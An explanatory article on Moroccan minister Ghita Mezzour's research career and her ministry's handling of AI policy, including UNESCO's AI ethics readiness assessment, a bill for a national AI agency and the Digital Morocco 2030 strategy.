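# Ghita Mezzour on Artificial Intelligence in Morocco and Africa

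## Ghita Mezzour's career and ministerial office

Ghita Mezzour is a Moroccan computer scientist who served as Minister Delegate in charge of Digital Transition and Administrative Reform from 7 October 2021 to 23 October 2024. In Morocco, a minister delegate runs a policy area under another member of the government, in her case Aziz Akhannouch, the Head of Government, a post equivalent to prime minister.

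Near the start of Mezzour's term, in November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Morocco launched its national digital strategy, Digital Morocco 2030, in September 2024, a month before she left office. Before becoming minister, she had used some AI methods in university research and in her own company. Press profiles call her an AI expert, but her research was mostly about other subjects, so the extent of her AI expertise is open to question.

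### Education and work before 2021

Mezzour was born in Rabat in 1985 and studied communication systems at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. *Ghita Mezzour*, a profile by the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, dates the bachelor's degree to 2006 and the master's to 2008. Mezzour earned a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in May 2015. Some biographies give its subject as electrical and computer engineering and others as "Computation, Organizations and Society". Both are right, since two departments awarded the degree jointly. At Carnegie Mellon, Mezzour worked with Kathleen Carley in a centre for the computational study of social and organisational systems, and the two collaborated for years afterwards.

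By late 2015 Mezzour was an assistant professor at the International University of Rabat. That November the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose her for Rising Stars, its programme for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. *Profile*, a partisan source later published by the Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM), a member of Akhannouch's coalition, uses "Rising star" almost as a title. Mezzour held a visiting post at the University of Maryland in the summer of 2017. She became an associate professor at the Rabat university in 2019 and was also deputy director of its information technology laboratory. *Ms. Ghita Mezzour, Minister Delegate to the Head of Government* (2024), a short biography from the state news agency MAP, also lists work as a short-term consultant at the World Bank.

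Mezzour founded the company Data in Seconds in 2018. According to Morocco World News (2021), the start-up used AI and "alternative data" to produce real-time information for international organisations, government agencies and private firms. Alternative data usually means traces such as online advertisements, as opposed to official statistics. In *Morocco is a hotbed of young talent* (2023), an interview with the alumni magazine of EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Mezzour described the product as "data-driven AI software" to help such bodies make decisions. She named no client or method, which makes the product much harder to judge than her academic work.

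### Why some countries' computers meet more attacks

The first part of Mezzour's doctoral thesis, *Assessing the Global Cyber and Biological Threat* (2015), examined explanations for differences in cyber crime between countries. Experts had offered plausible ones, but hardly anyone had tested them against data. In the second part, Mezzour built two computational methods for rating every country's capabilities in cyber and biological weapons. The methods needed only public data, and people without specialist training could use them. Mezzour checked the biological ratings against the historical record; the thesis abstract mentions no such check for the cyber ratings.

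The cyber crime work is the better documented half. *An Empirical Study of Global Malware Encounters* (Mezzour, Carley and Carley, 2015) used reports that Symantec's anti-virus program sent back from more than ten million customers between 2009 and 2011. Each report included the name of a malicious program, an identifier for the machine and the machine's country. The researchers used a catalogue to group the programs into families, and counted each family once per machine, however many alarms it set off. A country's score was the average number of these encounters per machine, including machines that had none.

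They then tested seven possible influences on the score: a country's resources (income and bandwidth), its users' web visits, its security expertise, software piracy, and its international hostilities, alliances and extradition treaties. They used a regression with standardised coefficients, which put all the factors on a common scale. The coefficient was 0.81 for piracy and −0.68 for the product of piracy and income per head (in logarithms). The negative sign means that the link between piracy and infection weakens as countries get richer. Both results were significant at the 0.1% level, and no other factor was significant. The model accounted for 64% of the variation between countries. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest exposure.

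The malware probably spread through street trade. Merchants in African cities sold software they had downloaded from file-sharing networks and dubious websites, where hackers had planted infected copies. Poverty sustained the trade. A copy of Windows cost $119, about 17% of annual income per head in the Central African Republic, and governments were reluctant to police licences because doing so would cut people off from the internet. Mezzour and colleagues therefore proposed that software companies, which were already losing money to piracy, adjust their prices to local incomes.

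The argument is sensible, but the evidence is somewhat thin. A correlation across countries cannot show that piracy causes infection. The ten million customers were spread very unevenly, from nearly a million machines in the best-covered countries to a few dozen in the worst, and somebody who pays for anti-virus software in a very poor country is probably not a typical computer user there. The researchers called their work a "first-pass analysis" and noted that the data came from a single vendor, were already about five years old and missed highly sophisticated attacks.

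In a companion study, *Global Variation in Attack Encounters and Hosting*, Mezzour used a different Symantec product, which blocks network intrusions, and found a different geographic pattern. Web attacks and fake applications were most common in Western Europe and North America, presumably because attackers target wealthier places. Eastern Europe hosted a disproportionate share of attacks, and the statistical analysis linked hosting to widespread corruption combined with good computing resources. Africa hosted the least of any region. Together with the malware results, this suggests that African countries are mostly victims of cyber crime and seldom a base for it.

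### Job advertisements and university courses

Back in Rabat, Mezzour led a project from February 2017 to January 2020 to measure the mismatch between Moroccan graduates who could not find jobs and employers who complained that they could not find skilled people. Carley was the American partner. The United States Agency for International Development funded the project through a grant programme of the US National Academies, whose page on it, *Data Science for Improved Education and Employability in Morocco*, describes the team's work.

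The team first surveyed 79 people in three cities, including employers, officials, recruiters, university staff and young people, and mapped who passed information to whom. Companies told universities very little about the skills they wanted, and young people heard little from either. The researchers also compared official reports and tweets, and found that universities wrote about teaching and research but little about employment, while companies wrote about their products but little about education.

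Next, the team collected job ads every week from more than ten Moroccan recruitment sites. Most ads were loosely structured text, and the same vacancy often appeared on several sites in different formats. The researchers used natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to remove duplicates and extract the job title, place, languages, education, experience and skills in a standard form. The hardest items to extract were soft skills such as teamwork, which employers describe in many ways. The new technique reached an F-score of 0.84 on soft skills, compared with 0.54 in earlier work. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision P, the share of extracted items that are correct, with recall R, the share of real items that the program finds: F = 2PR / (P + R).

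The findings from the ads are clearest for offshoring, meaning services such as software development and customer support that workers in Morocco perform for foreign clients. *Educating Moroccan Youth for a Productive Future* (2019), a Population Reference Bureau fact sheet on the findings, describes two mismatches. Call centres and similar employers asked for no more than two years of higher education but wanted fluent French, which Moroccans typically reach only through higher education. Software employers wanted about five years of study and knowledge of JavaScript, Java and PHP, but degree programmes concentrated on the most common international programming languages, which most local employers did not use. The second finding is a little odd, since Java and JavaScript are among the world's most common programming languages, and the fact sheet does not name the ones that universities were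 teaching.

Better matching also has limits. According to the same fact sheet, Morocco added roughly two jobs in 2018 for every five people who entered the workforce, so even a perfect fit between courses and vacancies would have left most of the newcomers without one of those new jobs. Mismatch may help explain why people with higher education were five times as likely to be unemployed as those with no degree, but it cannot be the only cause.

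According to the National Academies page, the team raised awareness through stakeholder meetings, talks and conversations with decision makers. The page gives no overall figure for the size of the mismatch. The Policy Center for the New South credits the research with improving the Rabat university's curricula.

### How far this was AI research

The job-market project used AI, in the ordinary sense of the word, to read job advertisements, but its questions were about employment. The malware study was a careful statistical analysis of a large data set and did not use AI in that sense.

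Sources describe this work in different terms. MIT's *Ghita Mezzour*, from 2015, lists Mezzour's research interests as cyber security, big data and socio-technical systems, and does not mention AI. *Project Description*, a biography for a conference of Morocco's higher education council (CSEFRS), says that the job-market team used "data science". By 2023 Mezzour was telling EPFL Alumni about "an artificial intelligence (AI) program" for studying the same gap between courses and jobs. None of these labels is false, since natural language processing is part of AI. Many researchers also changed their vocabulary in those years.

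Mezzour also had some standing in the AI field itself, as a programme chair of the 16th International Conference on Hybrid Intelligent Systems and an associate editor of the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Mezzour could fairly be described as an expert in applying AI and data analysis to social problems. But the thesis and the papers from these two lines of research are not about how to design AI systems, make them safe or regulate them, so Mezzour was a well-informed newcomer to AI ethics on taking office.

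### What the office controlled

King Mohammed VI appointed Mezzour as a minister on 7 October 2021. She told EPFL Alumni that politics had not particularly been a goal, and attributed her appointment to the government's wish for "greater diversity in terms of both age and gender". The magazine called her ministry "entirely new". It combined responsibility for digital technology and public administration reform, on the theory that the first would help drive the second.

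The administrative half of Mezzour's portfolio was substantial and had little to do with computing. Within seven weeks of taking office, she presented changes to the law on appointments to senior public posts to parliament, and the House of Representatives (2021) adopted them by majority on 22 November. This side of the portfolio also covered a higher minimum wage for government workers and fifteen days of paternity leave.

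The ministry's digital work was mainly coordination. Mezzour told a panel at meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that the department worked with other administrations on their digital plans and helped them simplify procedures, according to remarks reproduced in SAMENA Council's *Industry Updates*. The other administrations still ran their own services. *Morocco Approves Creation of National Commission for Digital Development* (Zouiten, 2023) reports that in November 2023 the government council approved a draft decree, presented by Mezzour, to create the commission. This was two years into the term, which suggests that the existing ways of coordinating ministries had not been enough.

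Other institutions handled several matters that bear on AI. A directorate within the national defence administration was responsible for cyber security, the subject of Mezzour's doctorate. NCSI's *Morocco* (2025), an entry in an international index of cyber security, traces the directorate to a decree of September 2011. A national commission, the CNDP, oversaw the protection of personal data, and the education ministry worked on getting computers into schools. The Digital Development Agency, a public body with its own board and director general, was already running digital projects before Mezzour took office. A minister delegate in this position could draft strategies, bring decrees to the government council and speak for Morocco abroad, but had to persuade other institutions to do much of the rest.

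### Moroccan AI policy in October 2021

Mezzour inherited little AI policy as minister. Morocco had spent a decade on national digital programmes, and the *Note d'Orientations Générales* (2020), a planning document from the Digital Development Agency (ADD), credited them with better infrastructure and several online government services but acknowledged major difficulties in carrying them out. A harsher assessment on the Moroccan site L'ODJ said that the Maroc Digital 2020 strategy and the specialised agencies had clearly not been enough, and that the Covid-19 pandemic had widened the digital divide. An official statement on the site Achtari24 lists AI among the ADD's priority projects for 2020, alongside data exchange between administrations and a "digital factory", but Morocco did not yet have a national AI strategy.

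### Replacement by Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni

Mezzour's term ended with a government reshuffle. On 23 October 2024, the king received the new government at the Royal Palace in Rabat, and Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni took over Mezzour's post under the same title, Faouzi (2024) reported that day in *Morocco's AI Trailblazer*. The local outlet Fes News said the Authenticity and Modernity Party had proposed Seghrouchni for the job.

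Seghrouchni is also a computer scientist, but has worked much more directly on AI than Mezzour. UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* lists a distinguished professorship at Sorbonne University in Paris, research at the computer science laboratory LIP6, and the executive presidency of AI Movement, the international AI centre at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, which works under UNESCO's auspices. Seghrouchni therefore ran Morocco's best-known AI institution from outside the government before becoming minister. Accounts of Moroccan AI policy sometimes confuse the two ministers, but the Jazari Institutes (a network of AI centres), the national AI conference of July 2025 and the Maroc IA 2030 roadmap are all Seghrouchni's work.

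## Mezzour and UNESCO's ethics rules for AI

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence early in Mezzour's term. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes it as the first global "normative instrument" in its field, meaning a text that sets standards for governments on AI. Mezzour's main public statements on AI ethics date from Morocco's effort to apply the Recommendation.

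### What the Recommendation asks of states

UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has an effect only if governments turn its ten principles into their own standards or laws. It is not legally binding, and governments do not ratify it as they would a treaty.

UNESCO's *Rapport d'évaluation de l'état de préparation à l'intelligence artificielle*, the 2024 report on Morocco, summarises the broad principles. An AI system should suit its context, have a scientific justification, treat people fairly and do no harm to sustainable development. Humans should make the decisions. Governments should ensure that people can find out how a system reached a result, and that somebody answers for the damage if it goes wrong. For example, a public office that uses a chatbot should always tell people that they are not talking to a human.

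Hardly any government would object to this. The difficult part is working out which existing laws cover AI and what is missing, and UNESCO designed its readiness assessment to do that.

### The promise of a national commission

Morocco announced in March 2022 that it would start applying the Recommendation, while UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, was visiting Rabat for the tenth anniversary of the city's listing as a world heritage site. According to The North Africa Post's *Ethics and AI*, the education minister, Chakib Benmoussa, made the announcement on a Thursday (24 March), but UNESCO dates it to 23 March.

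Latrech (2022), in *Morocco, UNESCO Pledge to Strengthen Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, quotes Mezzour as promising that Morocco would have a national commission "to monitor the AI situation in the country". The commission would also draw up a roadmap for applying the Recommendation. Some of the coverage overstated Morocco's progress. Latrech wrote that Morocco "has implemented" the Recommendation, when it had only announced that it would begin, and Azoulay welcomed the establishment of a commission that Mezzour had only said would be created.

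A steering committee on AI ethics followed, and Mezzour chaired its first meeting on 10 November 2022, more than seven months after the promise. The committee met again on 25 September 2023, with 19 people from ten organisations. UNESCO lists only two committee meetings among the project's activities.

Mezzour kept her promise of a commission and a roadmap only in part. She may have seen the new committee as the promised commission. Arabic uses one word, *lajna*, for both "committee" and "commission", and a headline on PAM's website calls the new body a national *lajna* for putting the Recommendation into effect. But its known work was to guide a UNESCO project, a much smaller job than monitoring AI across the country. UNESCO also advised Morocco in 2024 to give responsibility for AI to the new commission on digital development, whose decree Mezzour had presented the previous November. That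 advice would make little sense if a national AI commission had already been at work. UNESCO itself supplied the outline of a roadmap, in the form of 17 recommendations.

### How the readiness assessment worked

A readiness assessment examines how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically and responsibly, as UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) explains. In April 2023, Morocco joined a pilot project that UNESCO ran with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The other three countries in the project were Chile, Brazil and Senegal. That June, Mezzour met Eric Falt, the head of UNESCO's office for the Maghreb, to discuss support for AI and the digital transition, as Njoya (2023) reported for the site We Are Tech Africa.

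The process starts with a questionnaire that combines statistics with descriptive questions in five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. In Morocco, UNESCO and the ministry sent it to public bodies and companies and based discussions on the answers. They held a first workshop in July 2023 with 55 participants, four more on 17 and 18 October with 53, and a national symposium with 170. A team of Moroccan experts, with Saida Belouali in the leading role, then compared the results with international rankings and wrote the diagnosis and recommendations.

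UNESCO says more than 300 people took part. Its attendance figures for 2023 add up to 297, so the total probably counts some people two or three times. UNESCO also acknowledged that the consultation was not a survey, because participants had volunteered and nobody could correct for the resulting bias.

A bigger weakness, in principle, is that Mezzour's ministry helped to run an assessment of policies it was partly responsible for. This helped in practice, since 23 ministries and agencies cooperated and an outside team would have struggled to get as much from them. But it may also explain why some passages are generous. The report says Morocco had "provisions equivalent to" an AI strategy, although it says elsewhere that the country did not have one.

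### The symposium of October 2023

The symposium on responsible AI opened on Monday 23 October 2023, according to both UNESCO and Morocco's National Human Rights Council (CNDH). Mezzour called there for a comprehensive ethical framework as the basis of an effective policy on AI ethics, and said Morocco wanted to create a "dedicated system" for AI. That phrase comes from *Morocco Pioneers Ethical AI Implementation with Dedicated System Ambitions*, an English account published by the Moroccan embassy in Washington. It could mean a piece of software, a set of rules or a public body.

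The "dedicated system" most likely means an ecosystem. When a UNESCO official spoke in Rabat the following May, PAM's Arabic report used the word *manzuma*, which can mean "system" or "ecosystem", and the English-language press translated the same remark as "dynamic AI ecosystem". If Mezzour used *manzuma* in October, she was calling for a network of companies, researchers and training courses. This fits the rest of the speech. According to the embassy's account, the system would create new services, jobs and skills, and Mezzour also mentioned research centres in Oujda, Rabat, Fez and Benguerir and the needs of start-ups and outsourcing firms. On this reading, the system was industrial policy, and the ethical framework was the only proposal in the speech that dealt with AI's risks. The account does not describe what the framework would contain.

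### What UNESCO found in Morocco

UNESCO presented the report in Rabat on 17 May 2024. Gabriela Ramos, its assistant director-general for social and human sciences, said that Morocco was the first African and Arab country to implement the Recommendation. The report's narrower, safer claim is that Morocco was the first country in either region to complete the assessment.

The report found that Morocco had no law specific to AI. It did have laws on electronic transactions, consumer protection, data protection and cyber crime, which UNESCO considered a solid base. But the data protection law dates from 2009 and relies on people's consent to the use of their data. An AI system can deduce private facts about someone by combining data that are not personal, and it is hard to see how anyone could consent to that in advance. The law also exempts data collected for national defence and state security.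 This exemption matters because UNESCO named facial recognition surveillance as one of the threats to citizens' rights.

Liability is another gap, because somebody harmed by an AI system would have to rely on ordinary rules about fault or defective products. If many companies helped build a complex system, the victim may be unable to show who was at fault. UNESCO recommended that Morocco consider a special liability regime for AI and update its law of contracts and obligations. Morocco also lacked specific rules for buying AI with public money, although public procurement accounts for 15 to 17% of its GDP.

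The findings on data are mixed. Morocco ranked 35th of 195 countries for open data in 2022, and Ramos praised its policies as exemplary. But it scored only 60 out of 100 for data sources and 45 for data infrastructure on the World Bank's statistical indicators. A country can publish a lot of data that isn't good enough for AI. People at the consultations asked for common formats and a way to trace how a data set was assembled. They also raised digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the data, computing infrastructure and software it depends on. They were particularly concerned about cloud computing.

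Skills were a relative strength. Women made up 42% of engineering graduates in 2018, compared with 26% in France and 20% in the United States. The report lists about 36 master's and engineering courses in AI and related fields, but few modules on ethics or the philosophy of technology. Research funding was short. Total research spending was around 0.75% of GDP, and the only sizeable programme specifically for AI research, Al Khawarizmi, had a budget of 50 million dirhams. The report also cites a rise in AI publications from 89 to 1,123 in 2022, but the rate of growth is unclear because one passage gives 89 as the figure for 2012 alone and another gives it as the figure for 2012 to 2017.

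Institutions were the least developed area. Morocco had no AI strategy and was still waiting for Digital Morocco 2030. The country ranked 88th of 193, behind Egypt and Tunisia, in the consultancy Oxford Insights' 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI. UNESCO proposed that officials, companies, researchers and civil society govern AI jointly. It also recommended audits, continuous monitoring and "sandboxes", trials in which a regulator temporarily suspends some rules so that companies can test a product under real conditions.

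Industry representatives had worried throughout the consultations that strict rules would hold back innovation, and employers' groups wanted faster adoption. Others were more concerned about privacy and mass data collection. The two sides agreed on "agile" regulation, a term both could accept because it leaves most of their disagreement unresolved.

### The bill for a national AI agency

A month before UNESCO's presentation, Hanaa Benkhair, a member of parliament from the General Union of Moroccan Workers (UGTM), had proposed a much more definite measure, a bill to regulate AI. She registered it in the House of Councillors, the upper chamber, on 17 April 2024. IT Brew's *Moroccan labor union proposes bill for AI regulation* (2024) and Faouzi's *Morocco Proposes Establishment of National Agency for AI Governance* (2024) both attribute the bill to the parliamentary opposition. That is doubtful,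 since the union has long had ties to Istiqlal, a party in Akhannouch's coalition.

Under the bill, a National Agency for Artificial Intelligence would answer to the Head of Government and have its own budget, board and director. It would set policies and standards for AI, check that people followed them, run databases and represent Morocco abroad. The board would approve national AI strategies. It could also license people to carry out whichever AI activities it chose to specify. This is a very wide power, and the bill sets no test for deciding which activities need a licence and no penalty for working without one.

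The explanatory memorandum lists cyber attacks, deepfake videos, false information and hate speech as misuses of AI, and argues that people cannot yet fully trust the decisions of algorithms. It also argues that ethical principles already exist and the problem is whether anyone follows them, so Morocco should start writing binding rules. That is a fair criticism of the whole UNESCO approach. The memorandum is weaker on economics, where it maintains that AI needs talent more than large amounts of capital. This is not true of the most advanced models.

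The agency's director would have to publish a report each year on the general state of AI in Morocco. Mezzour had promised this kind of monitoring in March 2022. The memorandum lists a ministry for the digital transition among Morocco's existing assets for AI, but not a national AI commission, which is further evidence that the steering committee had not become one.

According to Faouzi, parliament could begin debating the bill only with the government's approval. It is unclear whether the government responded, or what had happened to the bill by 2026. Mezzour did not mention the bill in her reported remarks at the UNESCO presentation, which took place three weeks after the press covered it.

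### Mezzour on the risks of AI

On 16 April 2024, the day before Benkhair registered the bill, Mezzour spoke in Casablanca at a session on Morocco's opportunities in AI. The American Chamber of Commerce in Morocco organised the session, and the deputy chief of mission at the US embassy attended. Mezzour stressed the need to identify AI's opportunities and challenges, according to a paraphrased account on PAM's party website, which includes no example of a challenge. She also stressed the need to look for good practices that would support responsible and inclusive AI, and invited foreign companies to invest.

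A month later, at the presentation of the readiness report, Mezzour said that AI could raise productivity in every sector but also posed what The North Africa Post's *UNESCO presents Morocco's AI Readiness Assessment Report* calls "several challenges". Again, the article does not list them, but it is more specific about the opportunities: better public services, support for start-ups, and foreign specialists who would help Morocco become a "major producer" of AI.

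The National Human Rights Council was far more precise. Its secretary-general, Mounir Bensalah, who spoke at the same symposium as Mezzour in October 2023, wanted AI systems to leave people free to act and choose, without bias or deception. He also raised privacy, data confidentiality, stereotypes and discrimination, especially against women, and asked for transparency wherever AI supports a decision. He called for systematic evaluation of AI systems' effects to detect and reduce harm. The council had published 76 recommendations and 10 guidelines on AI ethics in December 2022, a month after the steering committee first met.

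Part of this contrast arises because a human rights body exists to point out abuses, while Mezzour was trying to attract investors. News agencies also tend to cut a minister's speech to its blandest sentences, so she may have said more than the press reported. Her ministry was a partner in the UNESCO report, which discusses deepfakes, opaque algorithms and the lack of a liability regime in some detail, so she had access to these concerns and probably understood them better than most politicians would have. In the surviving accounts, though, she left it to others to raise them.

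The accounts of these four events, from March 2022 to May 2024, contain no remark by Mezzour on the dangers of highly advanced models or on humans losing control of AI. Other governments were discussing such dangers at the time, and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England opened nine days after the Moroccan symposium. UNESCO's report on Morocco mentions the summit with approval. But it describes experts' warnings of radical threats from AI and their calls for a pause in research as alarmist, and its main concern is that such statements make the public suspicious.

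## Artificial intelligence in the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy

While UNESCO was assessing Morocco's readiness for AI, Mezzour's ministry was writing Digital Morocco 2030. The ministry launched the strategy on 25 September 2024 after two years of preparation, according to Middle East Online's *Morocco unveils ‘Digital Morocco 2030’ strategy* (2024). Mezzour left office four weeks later, so she was responsible for the plan but almost none of its execution. Two of the strategy's 26 slides cover AI, and neither contains a budget, a deadline or a numerical target.

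### Preparation and launch

The official text, *Digital Morocco 2030* (2024), is a slide presentation. It lists the consultations behind the strategy: more than 40 interviews and 20 workshops, five focus groups, eight citizens' workshops and meetings around the country. Companies, trade federations, training institutions and government departments took part. The slides don't record what the participants asked for, so it is hard to tell how much the consultations shaped the strategy.

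Mezzour presented the outline at the first meeting of the national commission for digital development, whose decree she had taken to the government council in November 2023. Shortly before the launch, she also told parliament that the government had set aside a large budget. According to the account on PAM's website, her ministry's investment budget had grown from 20 million dirhams in the first year to 3 billion, a rise of 700%. These figures cannot all be right, because 3 billion is 150 times 20 million and a 700% rise is only eightfold. The budget probably grew a lot, but this partisan account is not a reliable source for how much.

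Akhannouch opened the launch by video link. According to MAP's report on the ceremony, Mezzour thanked the public bodies, companies and associations that had contributed. The report includes no remark by her on AI. Employment minister Younes Sekkouri did bring up AI, saying that vocational training would help with the shortage of AI skills.

### Two axes and three catalysts

The strategy's two axes are putting public services online and building a digital economy that produces Moroccan products and jobs. Before putting a service online, officials are supposed to map every step a person has to take to complete a project, often across several offices, and remove the unnecessary ones. The economic axis covers offshoring, startups and the use of digital tools by smaller firms.

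Sources disagree about which three "catalysts" support both axes. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Morocco Country Commercial Guide* lists cloud computing, AI and connectivity, and talent. Digital Watch's *Digital Morocco 2030* also includes AI, but leaves out connectivity. The slides cover talent, cloud and connectivity first, then AI and inclusive use. Mezzour named talent, cloud and connectivity as the catalysts in parliament, and added that AI and inclusion had a strong presence in the strategy. AI was therefore most likely a theme throughout the plan rather than a catalyst. The distinction matters a little because talent and connectivity have numerical targets for 2026 and 2030, but AI has none.

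The cloud plan also matters for AI, since AI systems need somewhere to run. Moroccan operators would provide a "sovereign" cloud for the state and vital infrastructure, and sensitive data would stay in the country under Moroccan law. Other businesses could use data centres that the big foreign providers would set up in Morocco. The plan partly addressed the worries about digital sovereignty that participants had raised in UNESCO's consultations.

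### What the text promises on AI

One of the two AI slides is about public administration. The government would help departments consolidate their registers, improve their data management, open more data to the public and train civil servants to use data and AI. Starting with data is sensible, given how poorly Morocco had scored on data infrastructure. The government also promises "use cases" with a high social and economic impact, and others that improve services to citizens and businesses, but the slide does not name a service, a sector or a responsible ministry.

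On the same slide, the ministry promises to assess how ready Morocco is to deploy AI. UNESCO had presented its readiness assessment only four months earlier. The ministry may have had a more practical check in mind, but the slides don't mention UNESCO's report or its 17 recommendations.

The other slide is about the economy. The government would attract foreign AI specialists, encourage offshoring companies already in Morocco to sell more advanced AI services, and support research, startups and small firms. It would also promote Morocco abroad as a model country for AI.

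Neither slide deals with ethics, liability or regulation. Mezzour had called for a comprehensive ethical framework eleven months earlier, but her main strategy includes no step towards one. Slide presentations leave out a lot, and the ministry may have meant to handle these matters separately.

Mezzour's reported remarks on AI in public administration are no more specific than the slides. In May 2024 she had named better public services as one of AI's benefits, and the only point about AI in PAM's account of the commission's first meeting is that it is important. Neither the strategy nor the coverage of its launch identifies an AI service that the administration was already running. Digital Watch's *Digital Morocco 2030 strategy focuses on tech-driven transformation* reports that AI was in use in Moroccan courts and university learning systems, but it dates from after the launch and is not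 evidence that either use had begun by October 2024.

### The targets and their baselines

The official text contains most of the strategy's targets, with a starting point for each.

| Measure | Baseline | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World rank, UN Online Services Index | 100th (2024) | 85th | 50th |
| Offshoring jobs | 140,000 (2023) | 190,000 | 270,000 |
| Offshoring export revenue, dirhams | 17.9 billion (2023) | 25 billion | 40 billion |
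| New digital workers a year | 13,000 (2022) | 50,000 | about 100,000 |
| Startups | about 380 (2022) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Money raised by startups, dirhams | 260 million (2022) | 2 billion | 7 billion |

The e-government target has caused some confusion. MAP reported that Morocco would climb from 113th to 50th in the UN's e-government development index, but the U.S. Commerce Department puts Morocco 90th in that index in 2024. The strategy's own baseline is 100th on the Online Services Index, which is only one component of the wider index. The two are easy to mix up because one of the slides gives the goal as a top-50 place in the wider index and explains the difference in a footnote. The baseline to use is 100th, identified as a ranking on the Online Services Index.

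MAP reported that Akhannouch, in his speech, committed 11 billion dirhams (about $1.1 billion) for 2024 to 2026 and promised 240,000 new digital jobs. These are two of the best-known figures, but neither is in the slides, which give no overall budget and set a job target only for offshoring, of 130,000 new jobs between 2023 and 2030. The other 110,000 would have to come from startups and the rest of the digital sector, and there is no breakdown.

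Akhannouch described the figure of 100,000 people a year as young people trained annually, up from 14,000 in 2022. In the slides, however, the total includes graduates, people retraining from other fields, and 6,000 foreign workers whom Morocco would attract with a special technology visa rather than train. The graduates and people retraining add up to 13,000 in 2022, slightly below Akhannouch's figure for that year.

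### Training and money for startups

Retraining was the quickest way to reach such numbers, and the strategy relied on short intensive courses, coding schools and certificates. In a talk at EPFL, her old university, Mezzour said a project called JobInTech aimed to train 15,000 young people in digital skills across Morocco by 2026, according to PAM. This was a modest part of the plan, which called for 50,000 new digital workers in 2026 alone. Mezzour also told parliament that the number of young people in digital training had doubled. The account omits both totals and how many trainees found work, which was the question behind her research in Rabat.

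For more advanced skills, the ministry signed a contract at the launch to fund doctoral fellowships until 2026. MAP's report does not give the number of fellowships or their subjects, so it is unclear how many were for AI.

At the African Digital Summit in Casablanca on 8 October 2024, Mezzour said that the government had set aside 240 million dirhams "to boost the national demand for innovative services", according to Morocco24's *Morocco Allocates 240 Million Dirhams to Boost Innovation and Support Startups*. Buyers would give priority to local startups, which would also get subcontracting work and help with exports. Elsewhere, the strategy offers grants and loans, but a new company often needs a first customer more than a loan, so the idea was a good one. However, the sum was only about 2% of the 11 billion dirhams, and Mezzour did not reserve any of it for AI in the quoted remarks.

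PAM's account of the same speech has more about AI, all of it in paraphrase. Mezzour welcomed the choice of AI as the summit's theme and called the event a chance to discuss the technology's challenges and opportunities. She said the strategy called for using AI to develop the digital economy, and stressed the importance of skilled people.

### The Council's opinion on AI

*Quels usages et quelles perspectives de développement de l'intelligence artificielle au Maroc ?* (2024) had already given a much more detailed view of what Morocco needed. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, unanimously adopted this opinion on AI on 27 June 2024.

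Like UNESCO, the Council found no Moroccan rules specific to AI. It added that the country's international commitments, including those to UNESCO, had led to little concrete action. The state was slow to release public data, despite a law on access to information. The investment charter offered grants for AI projects, but only to those that met thresholds such as creating more than 50 stable jobs, which few AI startups could do. There were too few skilled people and too few teachers to train them. Research projects were poorly connected to one another and to the needs of industry, which the Council blamed on the lack of a "clear and coherent" national vision.

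Its main recommendation was a national AI strategy. It also wanted the government to:

- revise the 2009 data protection law to cover the data that AI systems use and generate
- create a public-private investment fund for AI and other advanced digital technologies
- offer tax incentives to firms that develop or use AI
- concentrate on two or three sectors at most, such as education, health and agriculture
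- develop a "sovereign" language model trained on Darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak, so that people with little schooling could use AI
- retrain mathematicians and other scientists as AI teachers

Digital Morocco 2030 met some of these demands. It promised more open data, more training, and startup finance from the first idea to later growth. But it was not an AI strategy, and it included no revision of the data protection law, no AI fund, no choice of sectors and no Darija model. The ministry had almost finished its plan by the summer, so it may have been too late to add them. The advice to choose two or three sectors was probably the most useful, and the strategy's unspecified "use cases" are a good example of what the Council was trying to prevent.

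The Council also raised a problem for the strategy's job targets. After hearing from Intelcia, a call centre company, in March 2024, it concluded that chatbots and voice assistants were likely to transform customer service, which employs tens of thousands of people in Morocco. Companies in the sector told it that AI would mainly assist their staff, which was a reasonable hope in 2024. But answering routine customer questions is among the easier office jobs for AI to take over, and more than half of the strategy's new jobs are supposed to come from offshoring. The strategy's remedy is to move the industry into more advanced work, but the slides do not address the possibility that the simpler jobs will disappear first.

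The Council was about as unconcerned as UNESCO about more distant risks. It mentioned the experts who had called for a pause in 2023, but regarded an AI able to do all human cognitive tasks as a remote prospect. That judgement looks much less reliable now than it did then.

### What Seghrouchni kept and added

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni kept the strategy and gave AI a far larger place in it. Kassouwi (2025), in *Morocco Anchors ‘Digital 2030’ Strategy in AI*, reported on the plans she presented to parliament that May. The plans to consolidate data registers, deploy AI to improve public services, attract foreign specialists and support startups in high-value sectors come almost word for word from the 2024 slides of Mezzour's time, so these aims did not originate with Seghrouchni.

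Seghrouchni planned a directorate for AI inside the ministry, which would give the subject its own officials for the first time. A new network of centres of excellence, the Jazari Institutes, would cover all 12 regions of Morocco. The plans also included a new Arab-African digital hub with the United Nations Development Programme, and two national courses in digital skills and AI for children and teenagers aged 8 to 18. Mezzour's strategy had proposed digital teaching from primary school but had not tied it to AI.

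Seghrouchni also planned ways of evaluating AI and interdisciplinary discussions of its social, legal and economic effects, subjects missing from the 2024 slides. A national conference in Rabat on 1 and 2 July 2025 was supposed to produce a shared vision of responsible AI. Kassouwi cautioned that many of the initiatives were still at the project stage.

Sovereignty also became more prominent. In 2024 the word had applied mainly to the cloud. According to MCG24, Seghrouchni told foreign ambassadors in Rabat that Morocco rejected a "choice between dependence and isolation" and wanted a national AI that was "controlled, useful, and integrated".

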